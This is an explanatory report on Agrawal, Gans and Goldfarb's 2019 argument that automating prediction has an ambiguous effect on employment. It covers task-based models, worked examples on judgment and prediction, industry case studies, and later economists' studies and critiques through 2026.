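# Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on the ambiguous labor market impact of automating prediction

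## Tasks, prediction and judgment: the ideas before the article

In 2019 the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb published "Artificial Intelligence: The Ambiguous Labor Market Impact of Automating Prediction" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They argued that nobody could work out in advance how machine learning, the technology behind most recent artificial intelligence, would affect employment on net, even in the short run. Machine learning automates prediction, they wrote, and cheaper prediction lowers the demand for some labor and raises it for other labor, so the net effect has to be measured industry by industry.

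Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are professors at the Rotman School of Management, the business school of the University of Toronto. All three also work with the Creative Destruction Lab, a nonprofit program for young science and technology companies that started at the Rotman School in 2012, according to the Lab's *Build Something Massive*. Agrawal founded the Lab, which lists Gans as its chief economist and Goldfarb as its chief data scientist. Their impression that very few AI startups were building products that plainly replaced labor came from several hundred companies they had looked at through the Lab. The connection also gives them a stake in the subject. In later disclosure statements, Gans and Goldfarb report that the Lab pays Gans and that both men hold investments in startups.

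### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The article's view of the labor market comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), a companion piece in the same issue by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Economists had usually modeled technology as making workers or machines more productive at everything they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead modeled production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, requires design, then spinning, weaving and dyeing, then accounting, transport and sales, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. In a task-based model, a technology's effect depends on which tasks it moves between people and capital.

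Formally, the tasks sit on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows toward the top. Capital does the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks that suit people raises N, and old tasks drop off the bottom. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, labor's share of income is N − I.

Total wages in an industry equal the value it adds times labor's share of that value. Automation raises value added because firms only switch to machines that save them money. This is the productivity effect. Automation also takes tasks away from people, which lowers labor's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Suppose an industry adds 100 in value and pays 60 of it in wages. If automation cuts labor's share to 50 percent and raises value added to 110, wages fall to 55. If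 it raises value added to 130 instead, wages rise to 65.

The machines that most threaten labor are mediocre ones, good enough to replace people but not to make the product much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. The same machine can also help workers in one country and hurt them in another, since replacing expensive, scarce labor saves more than replacing cheap labor.

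New tasks, by contrast, have a reinstatement effect, which is the gain in labor demand when work arises that people do better than machines. In the model, new tasks always raise both labor's share and total labor demand. Both effects occurred when American farming mechanized in the nineteenth century. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labor's share of farm income fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Yet labor demand in the whole economy grew, because activity moved to industry, which used more labor, and because new factory and clerical jobs raised labor's share within industry from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

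Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States since the Second World War. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement increased it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly offset each other. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement increased it by only 0.35 percent. Productivity growth also slowed, and growth in wages per head of population fell from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year.

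No statistical office counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labor share. They subtracted what changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and called the remainder displacement where it was negative and reinstatement where it was positive. They found that the results line up with separate measures of automation and new tasks. But the method assumes competitive markets, and a rise in monopoly profits would also shrink labor's share and look like automation.

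### A fall in the price of prediction

The task-based model does not specify which tasks a given technology takes over. By 2016, the Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had settled on an answer for machine learning. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), they wrote that economists had understood the internet boom of 1995 as a fall in the cost of search and communication, and they described machine intelligence as a fall in the cost of prediction.

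The rest of the argument is ordinary price theory. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it and find new uses for it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*, Agrawal compared prediction with arithmetic. Once computers made arithmetic cheap, people began using it for photography, which had previously relied on chemistry. A fall in the price of machine prediction also lowers the value of its substitute, human prediction, and raises the value of its complements, the things people use along with it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb built their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* around this idea.

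Prediction here means using the information one has to produce information one lacks, whether about the future or the present. Forecasting tomorrow's weather is prediction, and so is labeling a photograph or detecting a tumor in a scan. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote of prediction in this sense that "this is all machine learning does." The definition excludes the earlier kind of AI, in which experts wrote down rules for a computer to follow.

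Making a decision takes more than a prediction. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence*, which the three published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2017, described what they called the anatomy of a task. When a bank checks a credit card payment, the *data* are the details of the transaction and the customer's history, the *prediction* is the probability of fraud, and the *action* is to approve or refuse the payment. *Judgment* comes between prediction and action. It means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be, including insulting an honest customer by refusing the card and letting a thief use it. If the bank knew for certain whether a payment was honest, it could skip most of this work because it would not have to weigh the two mistakes against each other.

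The 2019 article divides work in the same way. A prediction task involves estimating how likely something is, and a decision task involves using that estimate to make a choice by weighing the outcomes. An extract from *Prediction Machines* in ICAEW's *AI is not magic* points out that this distinction had little practical use for most of history because people did both at once, in their heads.

The credit card example comes from *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a chapter from a 2017 conference. The chapter also states the definition in symbols. A decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state of the world. A prediction sharpens the probabilities of the different values of θ. Textbook decision theory takes the function u as given, but in the chapter somebody has to find out what u is, which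 takes time and effort. The model assumes that only people can do this, and much of the later argument about human work depends on that assumption.

### A worked example: when to order a biopsy

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's favorite case was radiology, a specialty whose end the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast in 2016. They noted that a scan can show how likely a tumor is, but someone still has to decide how high that probability must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. An example with numbers invented for this report shows how much this threshold matters.

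Suppose an unneeded biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 9. If the probability of cancer is p, skipping the biopsy does 9p units of harm on average and doing it does 1 − p. The biopsy is the better choice when p exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Now suppose that 5 percent of patients have cancer and there is no test. This is below the threshold, so the best policy is to biopsy nobody, with an average harm of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units per patient.

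A predictor that is right for 90 percent of the ill and 90 percent of the healthy would flag, out of 1,000 patients, 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are healthy. A flagged patient therefore has a 45/140, or 32 percent, chance of cancer, well over the threshold. Biopsying the flagged patients means 95 needless procedures and 5 missed cancers, for a total harm of 95 + (5 × 9) = 140, or 0.14 per patient, which is less than a third of the harm without the predictor.

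A doctor with poor judgment may gain nothing from the predictor. If she wrongly values a missed cancer at 1, her threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. No patient's risk is that high, flagged or not, so she never orders a biopsy and the true cost stays at 0.45. A doctor who errs in the other direction and values a missed cancer at 99 has a threshold of 0.01. Without the predictor, he biopsies everyone, at a cost of 0.95. With it, he biopsies only the flagged patients, because the risk for the others is about 0.6 percent, and he does as well as a doctor who values the costs correctly.

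| Cost the doctor assigns to a missed cancer | Threshold for a biopsy | True cost per patient, no predictor | True cost per patient, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 9 (correct) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 99 (too high) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Correcting the first doctor's judgment is worth 0.31 per patient with the predictor and nothing without it, so for her the predictor and better judgment are complements. Correcting the second doctor's judgment is worth nothing with the predictor and 0.50 without it, so for him they are substitutes.

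### Which judgment gains and which loses

That split has a general explanation. Judgment has value only where it changes what somebody does, and a new prediction alters which choices judgment can still change. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) worked this out for a choice between a safe action and a risky one in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence: Prediction versus Judgment*.

The safe action yields S. The risky one yields R if conditions are good and r if they are bad, with R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the average of R and r is less than S, so a person with no other information chooses the safe action. A machine reveals the conditions with probability e. Judgment, in this model, is the ability to notice hidden features of the risky action. With probability ρ/2 it has a hidden opportunity that adds Δ to R, and with the same probability it has a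 hidden cost that subtracts Δ from R. Δ is large enough that a known opportunity makes the risky action better even when conditions are unknown, and a known cost makes the safe action better even when conditions are good.

From the paper's payoffs one can read off what each skill is worth to someone who never misses:

- spotting hidden opportunities: (1 − e) × (ρ/2) × [(R + Δ + r)/2 − S]
- spotting hidden costs: e × (ρ/4) × [S − (R − Δ)]

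As the machine improves and e rises, the first quantity shrinks and the second grows. Suppose a retailer is deciding whether to open a shop in a new town. With no forecast of demand, she stays out unless someone notices an unexpected advantage, such as a very cheap lease. With a reliable forecast of strong demand, she opens the shop without needing such an advantage, so the useful colleague is now the one who spots a snag. If the same skill finds both opportunities and snags, prediction raises its value only when the possible loss, S − r, is more than twice the possible gain, R − S.

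So judgment does not protect workers in general from AI. As the authors wrote, "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI." They also found in the same paper that people will sensibly leave some decisions to the machine even when their own input would improve them, because attention is limited and watching every decision makes a person worse at judging the ones that matter.

The chapter on complexity treats judgment as slow thinking and reaches a related result. If working out the payoffs is too slow to be worth the wait, nobody does it and better prediction changes nothing. At intermediate speeds, prediction and judgment are complements, because a person who knows which situation has arisen need only think about that one. If thinking is quick enough, a person without a prediction machine would think through every situation anyway, so faster thinking helps most without the machine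 and the two become substitutes. The chapter's summary includes only the first limit, that judgment must not be "too difficult"; the second is in the formal proposition.

The chapter also discusses automating judgment. A car can drive itself once it has good predictions because engineers can program in advance what it should do in each situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculated that judgment would be automated in this way in both common and very rare situations. In common situations, somebody has already worked out the best action. In very rare ones, there is no useful prediction, so the sensible course is a default rule that a machine can follow as well as a person. Human judgment would be left with the cases in between. They contrasted this with the view, which they attributed to Acemoglu and Restrepo among others, that people keep the advantage in more complex tasks.

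The borders of the middle ground can also move. Agrawal and colleagues observed that each time a person overrules a machine, the decision becomes data, and with enough data the machine can predict what the person would have decided. They saw a few things that might slow this down. Some events are too rare to supply enough examples, privacy keeps other data out of reach, and workers who know that their choices are training their replacement have a reason to sabotage the training.

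## The 2019 article: how cheaper prediction can cut or raise the demand for labor

Agrawal and colleagues start the 2019 article from the point that a prediction has no value until somebody acts on it. Every prediction task is therefore tied to a decision task, and automating the prediction also changes how much the decision is worth and who can best make it. They identify four direct effects on labor. The machine may replace only the people who predict, or it may become worthwhile to replace the people who decide as well. Automated prediction may also help people make better decisions, or make new kinds of decision possible. Most uses of AI combine several of these effects.

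### Replacing people who predict

Machines replace people directly when a task already consists of prediction, as demand forecasting does, or when a firm can recast it that way. Recruiting, on this view, means predicting from résumés and interviews which applicants will do best. Keeping good staff means predicting who is about to leave and what would persuade them to stay. As prediction gets cheaper, firms have more reason to divide work into prediction tasks, so machines could replace people in more tasks.

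The article gives two examples from law. Kira Systems sold software that scans contracts and summarizes what matters in them, such as which party to a lease must pay for what, or which of a firm's contracts a merger would affect. The software takes a fraction of the time a lawyer or paralegal would. Blue J Legal's software predicts how a court would settle a question of tax or employment law. For example, a court will probably treat profits from securities as business income if the owner trades several times a day, and as capital gains if the owner holds them for decades. For cases in between, the software estimates the odds from past rulings and lists the most relevant ones. The company claimed 90 percent accuracy. With both products, a lawyer still makes the decision.

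Whether lawyers end up with less work depends on how many more cases clients bring when the price falls. Suppose a case takes ten hours, six for research and prediction and four for advice and decisions. If a machine takes over the first six, lawyers' total hours fall unless clients bring at least two and a half times as many cases. Agrawal and colleagues did not estimate the increase in cases or forecast whether legal employment would rise or fall.

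They were more definite about London's taxi drivers. To get a license, drivers had to learn "The Knowledge," the location of every address in London and the shortest route between any two, which took two to four years. Apps such as Waze then gave the same routes to anyone with a smartphone, which helped Uber's drivers compete even though the cabbies knew the streets as well as before. Agrawal and colleagues thought this surely reduced the cabbies' incomes but might increase the total number of people driving for a living if regulators let newcomers in.

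### When the machine decides too

Automation spreads from the prediction to the decision when better predictions improve a machine's decisions more than a person's. One reason is that machines can react faster. Suppose a car's radar predicts a collision one second before impact. The warning comes too late for a driver who needs a second and a half to react, but a computer connected to the brakes can still use it.

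Someone must also be able to specify in advance what the machine should do for each possible prediction. This is easiest when there are only two options, such as accepting or refusing a credit application. Driving involves too many situations to list, so developers record what a car's sensors detect and what the human driver does in response, then train a model to predict the driver's action. A&K Robotics used the same method for commercial cleaning. It fitted ordinary floor-cleaning machines with sensors and a motor and trained them on data from their operators. If the project succeeded, the operators would no longer be needed.

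The mining company Rio Tinto had gone further by 2019. Its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara region of Australia are extremely hot and more than 1,000 miles from the nearest major city, so truck drivers there are unusually expensive. The company first had people drive the trucks remotely from offices in Perth. In 2016 it deployed dozens of self-driving trucks, which used AI to predict road hazards and coordinate with one another. Prediction was the last part of the job that still needed a person. The high cost of drivers also made the switch more attractive, which is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

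Self-driving vehicles came to mines before public roads because mines have far fewer "edge cases," the unusual situations that nobody has trained the machine to handle. A mine's owner can also keep strangers off its roads. On public roads, edge cases were common enough and mistakes serious enough that self-driving cars still needed some human supervision when Agrawal and colleagues wrote. Warehouses, like mines, have fewer edge cases than public roads. Many already had vehicles that ran on fixed tracks without machine learning. Prediction then let swarms of robots choose their own routes and avoid collisions, which removed the need for human route planners.

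### Better decisions by people

In other jobs, better prediction makes human decision-makers more productive but does little to help a machine replace them. ODS Medical, for example, developed a pen-like probe for use during brain surgery that predicts with more than 90 percent accuracy whether tissue is cancerous. To be sure of removing the whole tumor, surgeons who have only an earlier scan often remove more of the brain than necessary. The probe helps them leave healthy tissue in place and find cancer they would have missed, but it does not help a machine perform the surgery.

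Bail is the best-measured of these cases. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who went to jail.

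The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. They dealt with this partly by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the additional people whom lenient judges release give some indication of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In one simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

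Agrawal and colleagues treated these figures as a possible gain in judges' productivity, since US law requires a human judge to decide. But the simulation measured the results of following the algorithm, and real judges often override it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) describes a US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendations between 2016 and 2020. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release defendants and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

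Judges respond to such tools, but the change in their behavior is not necessarily an improvement. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences when courts introduced risk scores, but detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

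The article's other main example, testing for heart attacks, draws on a 2018 working paper by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer. Many researchers had concluded that American emergency doctors test too much, because the average test brings less benefit than it costs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used machine learning to estimate each patient's risk and found that doctors were testing many low-risk patients and failing to test many high-risk ones. Better predictions could therefore improve health for the same spending, or cut spending without harming health. They would save the staff very little time, because doctors already decide quickly whether to test.

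Either case is hard to translate into a number of jobs. The demand for bail judges depends mostly on how many people the police arrest, which a better risk score would not change. A large fall in jailing would also leave jail staff with less to do, which Agrawal and colleagues do not mention. Their argument is stronger for emergency medicine, where finding patients who would otherwise have gone untested creates more work for surgeons.

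### Decisions that nobody made before

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people who cannot tell important situations apart tend to follow a fixed rule. A good enough prediction lets them choose according to the circumstances instead, and it makes some activities worthwhile that were too risky to attempt before.

The article's most concrete example is a system that Google's AI unit DeepMind built to manage data center cooling. It cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent by adjusting the air conditioning in ways that had not been practical before. The system itself makes these new decisions. Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo, Agrawal and colleagues do not assume that new tasks suit people. In their account, a new task goes to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply, so even many new tasks might not create many jobs.

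Their other examples had yet to produce any jobs. Seer Tracking predicts the paths of space debris. Its predictions could create work moving satellites out of the way and make it worth launching satellites that would otherwise be too likely to be hit. Better prediction of blood glucose could create work for people who manage diabetics' sensors, interpret the data and give advice on food and exercise. Researchers at the University of Toronto were developing an automated chemistry laboratory that could operate in places with no trained chemists. It might bring new industries to those places, although it would do so by making local chemists unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues called these examples speculative and wrote that the technology was too new to provide definitive ones.

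### Work before and after the decision

Better decisions also change the demand for labor at earlier and later stages of production. Atomwise, a drug discovery company, predicts which molecules are likely to bind to a protein involved in a disease. Chemists previously relied largely on educated guesses, and many of the molecules they tested were poor candidates. If more of the molecules tested are good candidates, each experiment is more likely to succeed, so companies have reason to hire more people to run experiments and to bring the successful drugs to market.

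For translation, Agrawal and colleagues cited a study that measured a 17.5 percent increase in trade after the online marketplace eBay improved its translation software. The study, described in NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* (2018), covered US exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new software translated a buyer's search into English and the results into Spanish. Exports of clothing and art rose more than exports of cell phones and books, which buyers can identify by a standard number, suggesting that language had been the obstacle.

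The published version, *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019), lowered the estimated increase in exports to 10.9 percent. That is still a large effect on sales. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that people do much of the work behind those sales, but they drew no conclusion about total employment. The study also doesn't measure what happens to translators, since eBay was replacing one translation program with another.

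### One tool, nine occupations

The same product can replace one worker and help another. Gmail's Smart Reply reads an incoming email and suggests three possible replies. In 2018, within weeks of Google making it a default setting, it was generating 10 percent of all replies sent through Gmail.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for workers this might affect in O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in almost 1,000 occupations. Nine of the occupations include answering routine inquiries, such as executive assistants, bank tellers, receptionists, legal secretaries and loan clerks. An executive assistant typically drafts replies for a boss, who decides whether to send them. With Smart Reply, the boss can choose from the tool's drafts and no longer needs the assistant for this task. A receptionist or a loan clerk decides what to send, so the tool only saves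 some typing. Agrawal and colleagues therefore count Smart Reply as replacing labor for executive assistants and enhancing it in the other eight occupations.

If clerks can answer twice as many inquiries in an hour and the number of inquiries stays the same, an office needs half as much of their time for that task. Workers who still make the decision are protected from full replacement, but employers may still want fewer of them.

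### Which workers should worry

Agrawal and colleagues concluded from cases like these that a worker's risk from automated prediction depends on how far their core skill is prediction. Human resources staff who screen résumés stand to lose, as do transcriptionists, whose skill is predicting which words to type when they hear a recording, and London cab drivers. Brain surgeons stand to gain, because better predictions make their core skill, which is not prediction, more valuable.

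The rule is a stronger claim than the description of the net effect on employment as "ambiguous", which is compatible with jobs increasing, decreasing or staying the same. It would count against the rule if résumé screeners' pay rose as their employers adopted the software, or if the surgeons who used the probe became less valuable.

A fair test of the rule, though, requires deciding what a job's core skill is before seeing what happened to the job. The article's broad definition of prediction makes this difficult. If writing an email, translating a sentence and choosing whom to hire are all prediction, then prediction could be the core skill of many office workers, and a researcher could easily put those who fared badly in that group afterwards.

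Automated prediction displaced the mine's truck drivers, though few people would call prediction a truck driver's core skill. Agrawal and colleagues cover such cases with a separate criterion, under which jobs are at risk when prediction is the main "bottleneck" to automating them. Whether it is the main bottleneck depends on what other machines can already do. A driver whose truck can already be steered by computer is more at risk than a surgeon whose instruments cannot, even if both spend their days making predictions.

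### Why factories may be a poor guide

Economists in 2019 had much better data on industrial robots than on AI, and it was tempting to extrapolate. Agrawal and colleagues gave three reasons for caution:

- Prediction always needs a decision to go with it, either an existing one or a new one, so automating prediction affects the demand for other work.
- Better prediction allows more finely adjusted choices and so improves decisions, whether people or machines make them.
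- Nobody could yet tell whether decision tasks would on balance go to people or to machines, and there was no obvious reason to expect either.

The contrast with factories is less sharp than this suggests. After a robot welds a car's doors, other people or machines still have to finish the car, and cheaper welding can increase the demand for their work. Prediction is distinctive because it can improve the quality of so many different choices. If nobody knows who will make those choices, there is reason to distrust both optimistic and gloomy forecasts.

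The factory studies had reached different conclusions about employment. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2018) reviewed several of them in *The Business of AI Startups*. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated that each additional robot in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced employment by six workers. A German study found that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. A study of 17 countries found a slightly positive effect on employment, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

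### How strong the evidence was

Agrawal and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the four effects. Such cases can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is or which effect is largest. Several also rely on what companies said about their own products in 2019 or earlier, and some have ties to the economists' own university, the University of Toronto. These include the chemistry laboratory and Blue J Legal, which U of T News' *Creative Destruction Lab* page describes as a University of Toronto startup. The same page reports that a co-founder of Atomwise made a return visit to the university.

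For the broader picture, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb relied on their impression that few startups at the Creative Destruction Lab aimed to replace labor. This is weak evidence about employment. The program exists to turn science projects into "scalable, financeable businesses," according to Creative Destruction Lab's *With 16 streams in 10 locations CDL celebrates its 10th program year*, and the AI its startups develop may differ from the AI that large employers build or buy. Founders also have reason not to describe their product as a way to fire people, and they may not know how their customers will use it.

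Bessen and colleagues tried to get around the founders' reticence in a 2018 survey of 179 AI startups, some of them alumni of the same program. They expected that firms asked directly about job losses would play them down to protect the industry's reputation, so they asked what benefits customers were paying for and which groups of workers gained or lost jobs. The startups reported enhancing human abilities more often than cutting labor costs, which matches the impression Agrawal and colleagues had formed. They also reported that their products tended to increase professional, managerial and marketing jobs and to reduce manual, clerical and frontline service jobs.

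The indirect questions make this better evidence than conversations with founders, but it still comes from the sellers. Only 8.3 percent of the firms in the survey's main sample responded. About a third of the 179 firms were not yet shipping a product, so some of what they reported about their customers' workers may have been guesses.

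## How economists used, disputed and revised the argument, 2019 to 2026

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded in 2019 that economists would have to measure AI's effect on jobs one market at a time. OpenAI made this easier when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because people in very different occupations got the same tool on the same day.

### One chatbot, thirteen markets

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, studied a large online freelance platform, reasoning that short contracts would respond to a new technology sooner than salaried jobs. They cite the article's distinction between prediction and decision tasks as a reason to expect mixed effects, but complain that economists had mostly studied such effects in aggregate data over long periods. They compared freelancers' monthly work from May to October 2022 with the first ten months of 2023. They used construction designers,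 whose work ChatGPT barely affected, as a benchmark, and matched translators and web developers with designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings.

Relative to the designers, translators took 9.0 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned 29.7 percent less. Web developers took 6.4 percent more jobs and earned about 66 percent more. Of eleven other groups, business writers and language tutors lost work, while the remaining nine, including contract lawyers, data miners and marketers, gained work.

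The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Freelancers in the two main markets took no job in their usual line of work in about four months out of five, so percentage changes in earnings depend heavily on how researchers treat those months. When Qiao and colleagues built the comparison group by a different method, the translators' loss of earnings shrank to about 15 percent and the web developers' gain to about 23 percent. Photographers had the largest increase in jobs of all thirteen groups, 24 percent, and it is hard to see how a text chatbot could have caused that. Perhaps construction design was doing badly for unrelated reasons, which would make every other market look better than it should by comparison and mean that translators lost more than the estimates suggest.

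Qiao and colleagues' explanation is that AI lowers a freelancer's costs but also lets some customers manage without the freelancer. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job. The freelancer's cost falls from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, while *S*(*a*), the most any customer would pay, falls as *a* rises. In a standard model of competition, each freelancer's workload is then proportional to *S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*, so it grows as long as better AI cuts costs by more than it cuts what customers will pay. Qiao and colleagues assume that customers leave at an increasing rate as AI improves, so after some "inflection point" every further improvement hurts freelancers. They think ChatGPT was past that point for translators from the start because it could do most of the job, whereas for web developers it could do little more than check code and look up functions.

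The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 gave them a second test. As the theory requires, no market that had lost work after the first release gained work after the second. But only three markets had lost work after the first, so there was little chance of seeing a reversal. In the theory *S*(*a*) can only fall, which leaves out one of the article's more hopeful possibilities, that AI creates new demand. By the same theory, the web developers' gains may not have lasted, since a customer can now ask an AI agent for a working website.

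These results fit the article's claim that the effects would be mixed, but they fit less well with its rule that workers are at risk when their core skill is prediction. The article defines prediction so broadly that writing code counts as much as translating does, yet the coders gained in 2023. The outcome seems to have depended on how much of the job the tool could finish.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, used the article's point that AI both replaces and enhances labor to create two scores for freelance work. One estimates how much AI changes how people do a job, and the other how likely they are to lose work or pay as a result. Writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development all scored high for change and lower for threat to livelihood, partly because AI also saves freelancers time on unpaid tasks. Saving that time may help them less if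 their competitors save it too. The 52 freelancers Latif surveyed in Nairobi reported that competition was intensifying.

### Do developers favor replacing people?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb saw no obvious reason for decision tasks to go to machines more often than to people, but other economists saw a bias toward machines in what AI developers choose to build.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that researchers like to copy human abilities because a person doing a task proves that it is possible and useful. Managers like to swap machines into existing tasks because they don't have to reorganize anything else, and because labor is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. When machines can replace workers, the workers lose the power to bargain for a share of what the machines produce. Brynjolfsson thought society loses too. If an inventor had automated every job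 in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless free pots and carts, but none of the medicine that came later. Acemoglu had made a similar case, and also blamed funding, regulation and tax rules that treat capital and labor differently.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) replied in *The Turing Transformation* that whose task a technology automates matters more than whether it automates one. They took a model of Acemoglu's in which a job has two tasks, one that needs a scarce skill and one that anybody can do, and added a large number of workers without the skill.

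To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one. A skilled worker who does both tasks produces 1 unit a day and can earn up to that amount. Unskilled workers are not worth hiring in this industry, so they earn 0.6 elsewhere. If AI takes over the skilled task, all three workers spend the whole day on the easy one. Each could support 2 units of output, but dividing the job between a person and a machine wastes 30 percent, and the AI costs 40 percent of what is left. That leaves 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84 per worker. The unskilled workers' pay can rise from 0.6 to 0.84, while the most a skilled worker can earn falls from 1 to 0.84.

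Total wages in the industry rise from at most 1 to as much as 2.52. This overstates the gain, because the unskilled workers were already earning 1.2 between them elsewhere. The combined income of the three workers rises only from 2.2 to 2.52. In Acemoglu's version there are no unskilled workers to gain, so AI can only hurt workers. Firms would not even have to adopt it, because the threat of adoption would weaken the skilled workers' position in wage talks.

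Agrawal and colleagues saw this pattern in several occupations. Navigation apps had let many more people compete with London's cabbies. An AI system that suggested answers to call center staff helped the least skilled most and barely helped the best. If AI could diagnose illness, doctors might lose their main advantage, but many of the about three million registered nurses in the United States could do more. Conversely, they argued, computers and the internet widened inequality by helping the well educated most, even though both mostly did things that people could not do and so should have been the benign kind of technology.

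The freelance data partly support this account. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs fell by about 14 percent for experienced translators and about 4 percent for less experienced ones, so the reward for experience shrank, but the less experienced did not gain. Cheap translation is more likely to help online sellers with foreign customers, who fall outside a study of translators.

Agrawal and colleagues chose their cases to show that the mechanism is plausible. They left open how common it is and who would get the money. In the example above, the AI's owner could raise the price of the AI until every worker earned 0.6 again.

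### What counts as good for workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) returned to the question with a stricter test in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and sort technologies into five types.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
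| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Ambiguous |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Yes |

The cases in *The Turing Transformation* mostly belong in the fourth row. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that such tools help people, but they also count the loss to experts. In their example, an AI assistant lets novice aircraft mechanics handle difficult repairs, which helps the novices but exposes experienced mechanics to new competition. A tool that trained mechanics to service spacecraft would harm hardly anyone, because that field is growing and has few existing workers.

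Much of this disagreement is about what to value. Moving pay from 1 and 0.6 to 0.84 for everyone is a success for someone who cares about total pay and equality, but a mixed result for someone who wants expertise to keep its price because people spend years acquiring it. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that threatened to make storytelling cheap.

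Calling the last row "unambiguously" good for workers is less informative than it sounds, because the row covers only new tasks that need human expertise. Technologies that create work for machines, such as DeepMind's cooling system, do not qualify. Even new human work may need little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe them as closer to more work than to new work.

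They agree with Brynjolfsson about developers' motives. Leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise than from extending it, and much of the AI field treats a machine that exceeds all human abilities as its highest goal. This is a reasonable account of what developers want, but it does not establish how customers will use the products. As Agrawal and colleagues argued, a tool meant to replace one worker may be used by another.

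### When one weak task spoils the whole

Two of the article's authors have since changed how they think tasks combine into a job. In the task-based model, tasks are mostly separable, so a machine can take over one without changing the rest. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer suggested that in some kinds of production, one bad component ruins the product. He called this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Many jobs seem to work this way. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who sometimes fails to keep time.

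Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assumed that output is the product of the task qualities and that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. For example, a job might have two tasks, each done at a quality equal to the share of the day the worker spends on it. Splitting the day evenly gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine then takes over one task, it may do it at a quality of only 0.4, worse than the worker's 0.5. But the worker can now spend the whole day on the other task and do it at quality 1, so output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the firm gains by using the machine.

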